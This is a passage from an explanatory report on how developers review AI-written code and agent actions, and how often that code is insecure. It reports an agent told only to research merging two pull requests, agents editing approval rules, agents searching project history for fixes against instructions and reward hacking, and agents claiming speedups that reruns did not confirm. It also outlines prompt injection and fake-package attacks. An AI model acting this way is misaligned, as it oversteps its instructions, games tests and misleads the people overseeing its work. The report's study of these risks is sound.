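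The surveys cover many more people and more recent tools, but respondents may overstate how much they check or forget checks they made. In both kinds of evidence, developers tend to rely heavily on whether code runs and looks as expected, and thorough reading is far from universal. Neither kind gives a reliable figure for how often developers accept vulnerable suggestions.

### Why some code gets less scrutiny

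Several of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed said they reviewed code more strictly if it was going into production, and less so if it was experimental or for internal use. This is a sensible way to divide limited time if the less strictly reviewed code stays out of production, but a successful experiment may end up in the product without another review. An internal tool may also handle customers' data.

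Developers were worse at adjusting their trust to what the code did. Bappy and colleagues found that developers placed similar trust in security-critical code and in *boilerplate*, the standard code that projects reuse with few changes. The participants and the researchers offered several explanations for weak checking, and these call for different solutions.

The first is effort. One developer told Bappy and colleagues that AI tools had made him lazy and that he would overlook things instead of reading line by line, but he thought the productivity gain was worth it. Participants in Barke and colleagues' study complained that long suggestions forced them to stop and read, and three had turned Copilot off before the study because it distracted them. Another participant said it was much harder to read code they had not written than code they had. An assistant may therefore save developers the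 work of writing code but make the code harder to check.

Time pressure can lead even willing developers to accept code without checking it closely. One interviewee blamed executives for pushing AI without understanding its security problems, and others described workplaces that put speed ahead of careful review. These are employees' accounts, and the study did not compare companies with tighter and looser deadlines. If the accounts are accurate, asking developers to be more careful will not help much unless they also get time to review the code.

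More time to review code won't help a developer who doesn't know what to look for. The developer who caught the flaw in the profile endpoint had less than two years of professional experience, while more senior participants missed serious problems. Specific knowledge seems to have mattered more than years in the job, although 14 participants are too few to rule out an effect of experience.

Some participants described vulnerabilities accurately in the interview but then asked the assistant for working code without mentioning security. The paper gives the number who left security out of their first request as all 14 in some places and 12 in another. Most participants also did not check the code for security at the end.

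AI-written code can also look better than it is, which one interviewee said was her biggest concern. In Tang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, even though the researchers had chosen that code because it contained bugs. Reviewers often treat messy code and careless names as signs that the author was not paying attention, but code from an assistant can have clear names, tidy formatting and helpful comments whether or not it is secure.

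Bappy and colleagues put much of the blame on the tools, which lead developers to describe what the code should do and leave security for later. They suggest that assistants should check for vulnerabilities automatically and warn developers about sensitive code. These changes could help with several of these problems, particularly for developers who would not have known to ask for them. But every participant in their coding sessions used the same assistant, so the study cannot show how much better they would have done with a different one.

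## Approving the changes and commands of coding agents

With inline completion, a developer judges a few lines at a time. A coding agent may ask permission for many commands during a single task and then hand over dozens of changed files, often as a pull request. Users of one leading agent approve nearly every action it requests, and most people in a large test failed to stop a dangerous one. Developers approve pull requests less readily, at least in open-source projects, but they merge many without any visible review.

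### How approving a command differs from reviewing code

Programmers often keep several versions of a project's code, called *branches*, side by side. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

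A command like this can be one line long and contain no bug. To judge it, the developer needs to know which branches match the pattern, who else is using them and whether anyone has a copy. A prompt that shows only the command omits this information.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a code reviewer looks at a finished change and can come back to it later. Someone approving an agent's action has to predict its effects before it happens, often in the middle of other work. Those effects may never appear in the code. For example, if an agent reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server, the diff won't show it.

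Mistakes are also harder to correct. If a developer accepts the unsafe student query, a scanner, a colleague or a security test may still catch it before release. Those checks come too late for a command that has already deleted a production database or published a secret key. A backup may limit the damage from a deletion, but the owner of a leaked key can only replace it, and someone may already have used it.

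Finally, a harmful request may originate with a third party. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. The resulting request may be unrelated to the developer's task, but the developer sees it among many that are related.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company doesn't explain the rise, which could equally be due to models proposing fewer objectionable actions or to users paying less attention.

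Most requests are harmless, so even a developer who studied every one would approve nearly all of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers are careless. Like the acceptance rate for suggestions, it also doesn't show what users refused, so the other 3% could include every dangerous command or none.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to the agent. But users have more reason to disagree with a plan than with a request to run the tests, and a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

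The approval rate also covers only the prompts that users see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and actions taken in that mode don't count toward the approval rate.

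### A test with dangerous commands

To measure how often people stop dangerous commands, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic planted them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

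Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence than the approval rate because it directly estimates the probability that flawed output is accepted, using dangerous commands in place of flawed code. The estimate was 86.4%, and with this many testers, chance alone would be unlikely to move it by more than about two percentage points.

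It is less certain how well the result applies to ordinary work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. People may reasonably worry less about deleting files in a practice environment, and some testers may have assumed that a study would not let them do real damage. The decline over a session is also less well supported than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

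Anthropic's replacement for most approval prompts, an automated check that blocks risky actions, stopped 89% of the same commands, and the company used this comparison to justify making the check the default. Its interest in the result is a reason to want the test repeated independently, though Anthropic was also admitting that a safeguard it had relied on until then worked badly.

The company also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a production database would count as seriously harmful. The rate across all sessions is presumably far lower, since the sample included only flagged ones.

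### What developers say about approving actions

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

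The 64% includes developers who are lax about only one type of action. The researchers also acknowledge that approving without a close look can be sensible when the action is familiar and low-risk. These caveats apply less to the 21% for sensitive files.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about their agents' actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs did look more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

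Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve requests without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards. The researchers compared the autonomy developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved each of the seven types of action without close review. Both increased together in 48 of the 77 combinations, though the correlations were weak to moderate.

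Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. Something the survey did not measure probably affects both awareness and review, since awareness is unlikely to make developers careless.

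Some developers may rely on watching the agent instead of approving each action. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching works well when an agent has misunderstood the task, which 65% gave as a reason for stepping in. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, which may finish before anyone can react.

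These are self-reports from volunteers, with the same weaknesses as the surveys about checking suggestions. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most of them because respondents finished too quickly. The researchers did not ask which actions developers had approved in advance through settings, so some respondents may have seen far fewer prompts than others.

### How much review agents' pull requests get

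A pull request gives reviewers more information than a permission prompt. They can see every changed line, run the code and take as long as they like. Public projects on GitHub also keep a record of the discussion, which researchers can study without relying on anyone's memory.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, collected 9,427 closed pull requests by four coding agents from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The data run to August 2025. Developers had merged 6,819 of them, and 1,501 of those merged (22%) had review comments. This count includes comments by bots, so the share with human comments could be lower. But a reviewer may also read a change closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting.

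The developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result in 6,337 cases, or 93% of the total, though a colleague may have approved some of these changes first. Less active contributors merged 19.1% of their agents' pull requests without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for the projects' core developers.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, a sample that excluded those reviewed only by bots. In 79.1% of the sample, there was no feedback that led to a revision and no changes by a reviewer. Reviewers had visibly shaped the code in 15.4%, half the time by asking the agent for changes and half the time by making changes themselves. The remaining cases were unclear.

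Reviewers had shaped 29 of the 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but only 1 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. This may be partly because people use the two tools differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers (the people who run a project) assign Copilot an issue and it opens a pull request by itself, whereas developers start Codex directly. A Codex user may therefore have read the code before the pull request existed, and GitHub would have no record of that review.

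Maintainers turn down many of these pull requests. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, they merged 77.3% of agents' non-security pull requests and 83.5% of people's. The paper also cites an earlier study of 157 open-source projects, where maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. These gaps are evidence against the idea that maintainers approve whatever an agent produces.

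However, a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found a fault. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected agent pull requests. Only 35.7% had clear technical failures, such as broken tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or inactive, and the researchers could find no reason for the rest.

A merge doesn't mean that anyone verified the agent's claims. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample included only changes that came with new or altered tests, so it doesn't represent all agents' work. A vulnerability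 such as SQL injection would go unnoticed if only untested inputs triggered it.

One speed improvement in the wider dataset was for the scheduling software Cal.com. The agent Devin added a performance test and claimed to have made a function 85 times faster. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. The maintainers had clearly looked at the code, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

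Qi and colleagues found that the content of a change did little to explain whether maintainers accepted it. The agent's history in the project mattered more, with the merge rate rising from about a third to 70% as its track record improved. It is reasonable to base trust on a track record, as people do with human colleagues, but a record of changes that worked is weak evidence of security if nobody checked them for vulnerabilities.

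### Changes labelled as security work

Maintainers seem to take more care when an agent's pull request is openly about security. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 such pull requests in data up to the third quarter of 2025, including fixes for known vulnerabilities, new login features and updates to insecure libraries. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 77.3% for agents' other pull requests. In an overlapping set of projects, they had merged 79.2% of the security-related pull requests that people submitted.

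The security-related pull requests also took longer to close, with a median of 3.92 hours versus 0.11 hours (less than seven minutes) for agents' other pull requests. The security-related ones received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for the others.

Much of the difference in merge rates comes from size. The researchers sorted the pull requests into three groups by description length, a crude measure of size. In the short and medium groups, maintainers merged about 85% whether or not the change concerned security. In the long group, they merged 53.4% of the security-related pull requests and 60.2% of the others. Three quarters of the security-related pull requests were in the long group, which lowered their overall merge rate.

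Reviewing security-labeled changes more carefully will not catch most accidental vulnerabilities, because the developer or agent that introduces one does not know it is there and so does not label the change. The unsafe student query would arrive in a pull request called something like "Add student search" and be treated as an ordinary change. Half of the ordinary changes closed within seven minutes.

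### Approvals through an employee's account

Many companies require someone other than the author to approve a change before it enters the *main branch*, the shared version of the code. *Who Approved This?* (Bashi, 2026) describes how coding agents undermined that rule at Bashi AI, a three-engineer financial technology startup in London where Bashi is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show who had approved each change.

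Bashi ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all using Bashi's GitHub account. One session reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, often through a script that first confirmed the automated checks had passed. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one by Bashi.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, not counting routine updates by a bot. All had passed their checks and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Bashi's account. At least 57 of those 71 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them, although the records indicated that two people had been involved in each.

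A person may still have looked at all 71 changes. Bashi had made some of the decisions and had an agent pass them on, but left others to the agent and kept no record of which were which. By 16 October, 43 of the changes had reached the live product.

The agents could also change the rules meant to constrain them, because Bashi's account had administrator rights. On 29 September, as a deliberate exception, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Earlier, in August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests, and Bashi learned of it only from a routine query.

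A single small startup can't show how common this is, and Bashi was studying a process Bashi had designed, with Claude's help. The paper also doesn't report whether any of the 71 changes contained a vulnerability. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap in its records. Agents can now also approve changes openly. Bashi notes that since September 2026, GitHub has allowed approvals by Copilot's code reviewer to count towards the number a project requires.

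Bashi proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. This would at least make the records accurate, but it would not ensure that the person had read the code.

### More changes than people can read

Agents can write code faster than people can review it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. More than half said it was difficult to review changes that were large or spread over many files. Half admitted sometimes approving code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

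On days when they reviewed code, engineers at Bashi AI gave a median of 6.5 approvals each. One agent-assisted change of about median size had 922 changed lines. At that size, a day's approvals would cover about 6,000 lines, which would take ten hours to read at ten lines a minute. This estimate is rough, and some approvals were for changes the engineer had already reviewed. Even so, that workload leaves little time for careful reading alongside the engineers' own programming.

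One of the two engineers said they usually read a good part of each change but not every line. Review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted comments, and the engineer checked their findings before deciding whether to approve. This keeps a person in charge of the decision, but a person who checks only the agents' findings may not notice problems the agents missed.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. In one agent-built pull request, the automated checks had passed, but when the engineer ran the tests five more times on a local computer, one test failed in three of the runs.

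## How often the suggested code is insecure

Researchers estimate how often AI-written code is flawed by giving models programming tasks and examining the results. In tests built around security-sensitive tasks, from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths of the working programs have been vulnerable. The share depends heavily on the tasks and on how researchers judge the code, and it is a poor guide to ordinary programming, where many tasks offer no opportunity for a serious flaw.

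### How the tests work

Researchers choose a task in which a known type of flaw can arise, such as looking up a student by name in a database. They have the model write the code, usually several times because the same request can produce different answers. Then they judge whether each result is secure by static analysis, by reading the code or by attacking the running program.

Static analysis is fast and gives the same result every time, but it raises many false alarms and misses many design flaws. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, hand-checked 120 AI-written programs that the scanner Semgrep had flagged. Only 11.4% were definitely vulnerable, while 39.0% could be dangerous under certain conditions and 49.6% were harmless.

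Human reviewers can take a program's purpose into account, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) divided 141 programs between two reviewers, who agreed on 18 of 20 programs that both checked. The reviewers looked only for the flaw each task was meant to provoke, so a program with a different flaw could pass. Some researchers use another language model as the judge. Egli and Balebako (2026) warn in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* that this can introduce hallucinations.

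A successful attack is the most convincing evidence of a flaw. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web application in 12 sessions, leaving the security decisions to the agents, and then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. A program that passes such tests may still be open to an attack nobody tried.

Researchers also need to check that the code works. A function that does nothing has no SQL injection flaw, so a model could score well on security by writing useless code. Early tests often didn't check for this, but most newer ones count code as secure only if it also works.

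### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) carried out the first systematic test of GitHub Copilot's security in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, while the tool was still a technical preview. They started from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and left out seven, mostly because a single file of code would not show whether the flaw was present.

For each of the other 18, the researchers wrote three unfinished programs in Python or C, none of which contained the flaw. They asked Copilot for 25 ways to complete each one. After removing duplicates and code that would not compile, they had 1,084 programs. They checked most of these with CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool, and the rest by hand.

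Of these programs, 477 (44%) were vulnerable. The share was 50% in C, where programmers have to manage memory themselves, and 38% in Python. It also varied greatly by type of flaw, as these examples show:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's input can run as code in another visitor's browser | 12 of 63 (19%) |
| SQL injection | A visitor's input becomes part of a database command | 33 of 57 (58%) |
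| Path traversal | A user can reach files outside the permitted folder | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| Poorly protected credentials | The program stores passwords in a form that is too easy to crack | 40 of 61 (66%) |
| Operating-system command injection | A user's input becomes part of a command to the computer | 55 of 66 (83%) |
| Null pointer use | The program uses memory without checking that it received any | 58 of 66 (88%) |

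Pearce and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and the flaws are not equally serious. Using a null pointer often just crashes the program, while command injection can give an attacker control of the machine.

The password results suggest that some of the flaws come from imitating old code. Copilot often chose MD5, a method of scrambling passwords that programmers once considered safe and that still appears in many older programs. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation tends to reproduce common practice, even where experts have abandoned it.

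In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 17 versions of one database task to see how the wording and the surrounding code affected how often Copilot's completions were vulnerable to SQL injection. Six of Copilot's 25 completions of the original version were vulnerable. When the file already contained another database function, none of 18 completions were vulnerable if that function was safe, and 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe.

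Other changes had less effect. Adding "in a secure manner" to the instructions produced 10 vulnerable completions out of 25, more than the original, but with so few samples the increase could easily be due to chance. In all, 152 of the 407 programs in this experiment (37%) were vulnerable.

A third experiment used Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and 56 of its 198 programs (28%) contained a hardware weakness. Across the three experiments, 685 of 1,689 programs were vulnerable, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 40%.

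Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part of the first experiment with a newer version of Copilot. The share of suggestions that were vulnerable fell by about ten percentage points, from 36.5% to 27.3% according to their abstract or from 35.4% to 25.1% according to their introduction. They also used a newer version of CodeQL and a stricter rule for removing duplicates, which may explain some of the drop.

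The improvement was also uneven. Copilot no longer wrote passwords or keys into the code in any of the 47 suggestions tested for this. But on one of the three SQL tasks, 19 of 27 suggestions were vulnerable, up from 12 of 25 in the original study.

### Why 40% is not the rate for all code

Pearce and colleagues designed their tasks so that a simple, working answer could easily contain a flaw. This is a sensible way to study flaws, since ordinary tasks would produce few of them. The 40% therefore applies to code written in risky situations, whereas most programming also includes routine work such as changing the colour of a button, renaming a variable or calculating an average.

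To estimate the rate for all suggestions, we would need to know how often developers ask for security-sensitive code:

**P(flawed) = P(sensitive) × P(flawed given sensitive) + P(other) × P(flawed given other)**

If one suggestion in ten is security-sensitive, 40% of those are flawed, and the other nine in ten are harmless, then 4% of all suggestions are flawed. The one-in-ten figure is invented for illustration. It would be much higher for someone building a login system and close to zero for someone drawing graphs from their own data.

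The mix of flaws in the test is also artificial, because each weakness got three tasks regardless of how often developers encounter it. Real projects contain far more surrounding code than these short files did, and the second experiment showed that surrounding code can strongly influence the result in either direction.

But the 40% figure leaves out some flaws. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its task was designed to provoke, so a login page that resisted SQL injection but stored passwords badly could count as safe. They also treated incomplete code leniently. If Copilot built an unsafe database command but stopped before sending it to the database, they marked the program as not vulnerable.

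The figure is therefore evidence that Copilot often got security-sensitive code wrong in 2021. It can't be multiplied by the number of suggestions developers accept to estimate how many vulnerabilities Copilot introduced worldwide.

### Agents working on real projects

Coding agents change whole projects, so tests based on short files are less informative about them. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced SusVibes, a more realistic benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) first released in December 2025.

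Researchers began with more than 20,000 changes that had fixed vulnerabilities in open-source software. For each suitable change, they took the version of the software just before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature. An AI system then wrote a request describing what the feature should do, without mentioning security, and a coding agent had to rebuild the feature.

The researchers ran two sets of tests on the result, one to check that the feature worked and one to check for the vulnerability that people had later fixed. A task qualified for the benchmark only if the old human-written version worked but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed everything. The researchers also checked the security tests by hand and rewrote any that would have rejected a safe solution merely for being written differently.

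The final set contains 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. On average, the projects have 236,000 lines of code and the human solution changes 175 lines, so these tasks are much larger than finishing a function.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and revise its work. Claude 4 Sonnet with the SWE-agent framework produced working code most often, in 57.0% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8%. Nearly four in five of its working solutions therefore contained the vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro with SWE-agent produced code that was both working and secure slightly more often, in 12.9% of tasks, although its code worked in only 37.1%.

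In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a user's password in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. The secure version performs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately for those accounts. An attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist, then target those people. The agent's function gave the right answer for every password, and a person testing the login page by hand would probably not notice the difference in speed.

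*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen and colleagues, takes a similar approach to C and C++, using 105 tasks from 41 projects. They objected to starting from the version just before a fix, because it may be years later than the version where the mistake was first made. They therefore traced each vulnerability back to the change that introduced it, and gave agents the same job the developer had, in the same version of the project. Tracing was so difficult that only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities remained after it, and further checks reduced these to 105.

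They ran the project's own tests to see whether each solution worked, then ran a program that triggered the original vulnerability to see whether it had come back. They also used Semgrep to scan for new flaws. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code in 46.7% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 23.8%. About half of its working solutions were secure, compared with a fifth for the leading combination in Zhao and colleagues' test.

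The two results don't necessarily conflict. Chen and colleagues used a newer Claude model and different programming languages, and considered only memory-handling flaws. Semgrep's false alarms also make their results look slightly worse than they should. Across the main combinations they tested, an average of 11.6% of solutions were working and secure, and even if every Semgrep alert had been false, the figure would have been only about 16.5%.

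In both benchmarks, a model that was better at writing working code was not always better at writing secure code. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 each produced working solutions about 40% of the time, but about 14% of DeepSeek's solutions both worked and were secure, compared with about 9% of Claude's.

### Whether security instructions help

Asking for secure code may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues tested two stronger instructions with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. The first told the agent to choose the relevant weaknesses from a list before it started and then avoid them. The second told it exactly which weakness the task could lead to. The comparison group had already received a general reminder to consider security, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of that reminder alone.

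| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent identifies the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

With the extra instructions, the share of secure solutions rose slightly, from 11.8% to 15.1%. That is six more successes on 186 tasks, a difference that could be partly luck. The agent also broke more features when it had to identify the risks itself, perhaps because it focused on security at the expense of what the user had asked for.

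The agent wrote insecure code partly because it often failed to identify the relevant weakness, even though it chose about seven types per task and most tasks had only one that mattered. When its code worked but was insecure, its list had included only 56% of the relevant weaknesses. Even when the researchers named the weakness, most of its working solutions were insecure.

Naming the exact flaw in advance also requires knowledge that many users lack. A developer who has never heard of a timing attack can realistically give only the general reminder, and 79% of the working solutions produced with that reminder were still vulnerable.

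### Whether newer models are safer

Veracode, which sells software security testing, reports that models wrote secure code in about 55% of its tests in 2025 and about 56% in 2026. An average across many models can stay flat while the best ones improve, so these figures don't necessarily mean, as some people think, that AI code is not getting any safer. A lesser concern is that Veracode's business depends on companies worrying about insecure code, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

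Endor Labs, another security company, provides better evidence on the leading models by running an extended version of SusVibes and publishing the scores. The table combines figures from its *AI Code Security Benchmark* with the June 2026 results for the two newest models, which Hyrax (2026) reported.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
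| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

The first three rows fit the pessimistic view well. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, Claude Code became much better at building working features, but the share of those features that were secure barely changed.

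The last two rows don't fit this pattern. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are the easiest to compare because both ran in Cursor and produced working code in 84.9% of tasks. GPT-5.5's code was secure about twice as often. With roughly 200 tasks, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5's percentage is harder to interpret because the model solved fewer tasks, and the flaw may have been easier to avoid in those.

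Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* reports that by September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the table for both working and secure code. The best models have therefore made some progress, although even GPT-5.5 left the vulnerability in more than 70% of its working solutions in June.

Small differences on this leaderboard mean very little, because Endor Labs has revised its scoring. The secure figure for the same Cursor run with Opus 4.6 rose from 7.8% in Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* to 11.2% in the later table, while the figure for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 fell from 10.1% to 8.4%.

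Cheating is a more serious problem. The tasks come from public projects whose vulnerabilities have already been fixed, so a model may have seen the fix during training. Some agents also searched the project's version history for the fix, against instructions. Endor Labs added checks for this, but its *Recall, Not Reasoning* reports that further cheating and scoring mistakes had inflated some results. Claude Opus 4.8's strong initial scores prompted particular scrutiny. After the corrections, Cursor with GPT-5.5 was still the strongest on security, and code still worked far more often than it was secure.

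Endor Labs now excludes some tasks from the score and uses them as traps. If an agent passes one, the company inspects how it got the answer. This is a good idea, but it can't rule out that a model remembered a fix in some less obvious way. If some recall goes undetected, the true security figures are lower than the published ones.

Other tests rank the models differently. In early 2026, the *Trusted Vibing Benchmark* from Armis, also a security company, put Gemini 3.1 Pro far ahead of its competitors, but GPT-5.4 beat it on security in Endor Labs' table that March. Armis also found that some newer models did worse on security than the versions they replaced. It blamed "reward hacking", meaning that the models produced working code at the expense of security.

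### Packages that don't exist

Most programs depend on *packages*, bundles of ready-made code that developers download from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models using 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models didn't exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

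Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker who learns which package names models tend to invent can register one and fill the package with malicious code. The next developer who follows the suggestion will install it. If no one has registered the invented name, the installation fails harmlessly and the developer looks for another package.

Unlike SQL injection, this attack can work even when the suggested code has no flaw, so a scanner that looks for unsafe patterns may flag nothing. Running the code to check it isn't safe either, because installing the malicious package may be enough to run the attacker's program. Once the attacker has registered the package's name, the developer also no longer gets the error message that would have warned them.

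The package does harm only if it is installed. A developer using a chatbot has to copy the install command, and can first check who published the package and how long it has existed. A coding agent may run the command itself, and then the only human check is a permission prompt, if the user still sees one.

Spracklen and colleagues tested older models, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. An agent that can search the package registry may also detect that a suggested package doesn't exist, but it is less likely to flag a name that an attacker has already registered.

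### How human programmers compare

None of these figures shows whether AI code is less secure than human code, because people also write vulnerable code, and the models learned many of their vulnerabilities from it.

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took C and C++ code in which people had introduced vulnerabilities, removed the faulty part and asked Copilot to fill it in. Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in about a third of cases and the later human fix in about a quarter. In the rest it wrote different code, which could be safe or contain another flaw. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

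That conclusion is too favorable to Copilot because the researchers chose only cases where a person had made a mistake, which set the human failure rate at 100% before the test began. The study did not measure how often Copilot would write unsafe code where a person had written safe code.

The agent benchmarks have the same bias. Every task in SusVibes exists because people once wrote a vulnerable version of the feature, and *SecureVibeBench* goes back to the exact change that introduced the vulnerability. If an agent leaves the flaw in 79% of its working solutions, the human code it replaced still had the flaw every time. These benchmarks are good for comparing agents with each other, but not for showing whether agents write more or less secure code than people.

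In Chen and colleagues' Semgrep results, 4.9% of agents' solutions were suspicious when every new alert counted. The figure fell to 2.6% when the researchers ignored alerts that the human solution had also triggered, so Semgrep would have flagged a person's code too in about half of the suspicious cases. This is weak evidence because so many alerts were false alarms, but it shows how much leaving out a human comparison can exaggerate the problem.

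According to Egli and Balebako, researchers who want to fairly compare the security of code written by people and by models should give both the same instructions and run their code in the same environment. They should also compare similar levels of skill, because comparing an experienced engineer with a small, cheap model would tell us little about people and models in general. Before judging the code's security, they should check that it works.

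Earlier comparisons of human and AI code had limitations. In one study of more than 500,000 programs, the models worked from descriptions of finished human code, so their task differed from that of the original programmers. Another gave both sides the same instructions but had only one human programmer. Egli and Balebako found that such studies contradicted each other on whether humans or models wrote safer code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and likewise found both improvements and risks.

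To try out their method, Egli and Balebako gave each of five OpenAI models the same 13 Python exercises 60 times. Of a possible 3,900 programs, 2,615 gave the correct answer. They compared these with working human solutions from the internet, including some from a public leaderboard. The researchers acknowledge that these solutions were not a fair sample of human programmers' work, and they didn't claim that either the models or the humans did better.

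The scanner found few security problems in either the human or the model-written code. The problems tended to occur in the same exercises across different models, and some seemed to appear in the human code too. If that pattern holds in larger studies, the choice of task will matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the code. Both would then look much safer in a test of mostly harmless exercises than in one of mostly difficult security problems.

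### The missing developer

In all of these tests, the researchers treat the model's output as the finished program. Nobody rejects a suggestion, corrects a query or asks the agent why it skipped a check, so the results include many flaws that a careful developer could remove.

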